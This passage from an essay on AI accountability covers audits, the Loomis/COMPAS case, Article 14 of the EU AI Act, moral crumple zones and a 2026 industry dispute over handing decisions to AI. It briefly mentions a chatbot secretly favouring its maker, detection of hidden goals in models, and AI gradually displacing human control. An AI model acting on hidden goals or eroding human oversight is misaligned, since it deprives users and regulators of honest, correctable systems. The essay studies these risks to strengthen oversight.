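The thesis is a forecast based on economic reasoning and historical comparisons, so no experiment tests it. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. But progress might slow before the loss became permanent if the process damaged the institutions that AI companies rely on or provoked a strong enough public reaction.

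### Evidence that a court can weigh

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) argues that audits produce information, which courts, regulators or citizens' groups then have to understand and apply. The audit itself doesn't correct or punish anyone. If its methods are weak, the company can more easily dispute what the findings mean.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that shows the difficulty. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. When the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, he mentioned Loomis's high score on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program's maker kept the formula secret, so Loomis could check the facts that went into the program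 but not how it turned them into a score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS risk scores but must not let them decide a sentence. It also required each report to carry a written warning that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether such scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers.

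A judge who reads the warning knows to be careful, but not whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. Even if COMPAS were more accurate than judges on average, Loomis would have had no way to show that it was wrong about him. The company could have solved much of the problem in his case by publishing the formula, but if the developer of a large language model disclosed every parameter, a court could still answer few questions about the model's output.

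Regulators will face similar questions about AI models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets the AI Office, an EU enforcement body, investigate the systems it supervises by ordering a company to provide access to them and explain them, and by appointing independent experts. Before ruling against a company, the Office must share its preliminary findings, and the company has a right to see the file, apart from confidential material. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

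Suppose an investigator agent reports that a chatbot secretly favours its maker, and the AI Office wants to act on this. Its officials, the company's lawyers and perhaps a court will examine the evidence. A judge model's score of 9 out of 10 would be hard to defend, because the company could say that the judge model is biased and nobody could easily show otherwise. Forty pairs of questions, each pair differing only in the company's name, would be much stronger evidence when presented with the chatbot's answers, because anyone involved could read them and the company could rerun them. Automated tools can produce either kind of evidence, so accountability is a reason to choose tools whose evidence people can check.

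Judges don't need to understand the tool's inner workings, just as they don't need to know the chemistry of a breath test, if the tool has a known error rate and the defence can call an expert to challenge the result. But tools that look for hidden goals have so far been validated only on goals that researchers planted, so for now the court needs the underlying evidence, or an expert who can explain it and answer questions.

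Experts also need access to AI companies. In September 2026, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside them. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. AI could now read the documents, but the staff would still be the best people to ask why they made a particular choice.

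Auditors who work beside the staff may befriend them and become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". She and Chiodo also object that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but outsiders would have trouble checking this without seeing what it had removed.

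### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, has five paragraphs. Under the first, providers, the companies that supply a system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under the third, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

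The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
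- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure

The fifth paragraph concerns systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

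Clauses (a) and (c) legally require only a modest level of human understanding. A radiographer could satisfy (a) by knowing that a system often misses small fractures in children, without knowing how it reads an X-ray. Clause (c) refers to available interpretation tools and doesn't require anyone to develop better ones. Clause (b) may achieve little by itself, because in the experiments on overreliance people accepted many wrong answers even when they had what they needed to notice the mistake, and the power to override in (d) is useful only to people who can tell when to use it.

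Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A regulator could argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system if tests show they miss most of its errors. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying this part of the act, and could recommend such tests in them.

None of these requirements applies yet. Under the original timetable, all of the act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and the burden on companies. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of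 high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also relaxed a separate duty on organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### When oversight protects the system

Green studied 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, as when a judge considers a risk score. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions based on facial recognition.

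According to Green, most of the research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without correcting them. An agency that could not justify letting a biased program decide who gets benefits can adopt it anyway by promising that an official will check each case. If the official misses the program's errors, the applicants are no better off, and the agency and the program's vendor can blame the official.

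Elish (2019) names this last problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error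 in a front-page headline.

Elish argues that the blame fell on the operators when other people had shaped what they could see and do. The designers had left out the display, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. The accident also shows a danger in giving people the power to override a system they don't understand. The operators had the kind of authority that clauses (d) and (e) of Article 14 describe, and they used it to turn off the equipment that would have cooled the reactor.

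An AI auditor could end up in a similar position. Suppose a company asks her to approve a new model after she has read an analysis agent's ten-page summary of 2,000 transcripts. If the model later causes harm, her signature is on the report, although she had neither the time to read the transcripts nor the authority to delay the release. It would be fairer to hold her responsible only for what she could have discovered and changed, and to hold the managers who set her deadline responsible for the rest.

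Green proposes that governments adopt what he calls institutional oversight, rather than abandon oversight or ban algorithms outright. His proposal has two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must first justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. It must then publish the justification and wait for democratic review and approval. The agency may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even if a person checks every decision.

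An agency could get such evidence by planting errors in a trial run. If its officials caught only a few, it would have to redesign the checks or drop the system. But the second stage of Green's proposal also depends on human understanding, because somebody outside the agency has to judge whether the trial was fair and the result was good enough. If nobody could follow the public review, it would provide the same false security as having an official check each case.

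### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly over how much decision-making people should hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer if statistics show that the cars are safer.

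Mills also quoted Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that Amodei has often spoken in favor of human control, and said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

On the other side, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Critics of the view reportedly held at Anthropic fear that each transfer of authority would make the next one easier.

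Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between AI that governs and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said companies may need to slow or stop some uses, including using AI to help build its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

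Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). These companies all sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, so each has a commercial interest in how the public sees the question.

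Both sides say publicly that people should govern, and both are building AI to carry out complex tasks. It is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using rules derived from human values. Distributing resources is a task a program could complete, but it is also much of what governments do.

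The argument from authority suggests one way to decide which tasks people can delegate to AI without understanding its reasoning. Doctors can find out whether a cancer drug works by testing it on patients, even if nobody can follow how an AI designed it. No trial could show that a distribution of income is right, so people would have to understand and debate the reasons for it. This distinction wouldn't catch every problem, because thousands of separate tasks, each reasonable to delegate, could together leave people with little say. Altman warned the UN Security Council in September about systems that make decisions people "no longer understand or control".

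### Who needs to understand

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". That would be much worse than now, when most people don't understand most things but somebody usually does. Most people couldn't check the design of a bridge or the wording of a pension contract, but they manage because they can hire an engineer or a lawyer who has no stake in the other side's success.

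So neither the argument from authority nor the argument from accountability requires everyone to understand AI models. The family that was refused a flat needs to know the main reasons in a form it can dispute, such as an income figure that it can show is wrong. The councillors need to know which values the system puts first and how often their own checks catch its mistakes. Voters need to know where the government uses AI and who answers for it. Only specialists need to be able to trace a decision to the model's activations or judge whether a probe works.

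Those specialists can't all work for the developers. If only Anthropic's staff could interpret Claude, courts and regulators would have to take the company's word for the findings, and much of the authority over the model would pass to Anthropic. A handful of independent experts wouldn't be enough either. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work.

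AI could make expert help much cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, and Kim and colleagues hope agentic interpretability will keep lay people from falling too far behind. With a good AI adviser, the family might find the wrong income figure in minutes. But they would have to trust the adviser, which raises the regress problem again, especially if the adviser ran on the same model as the council's system.
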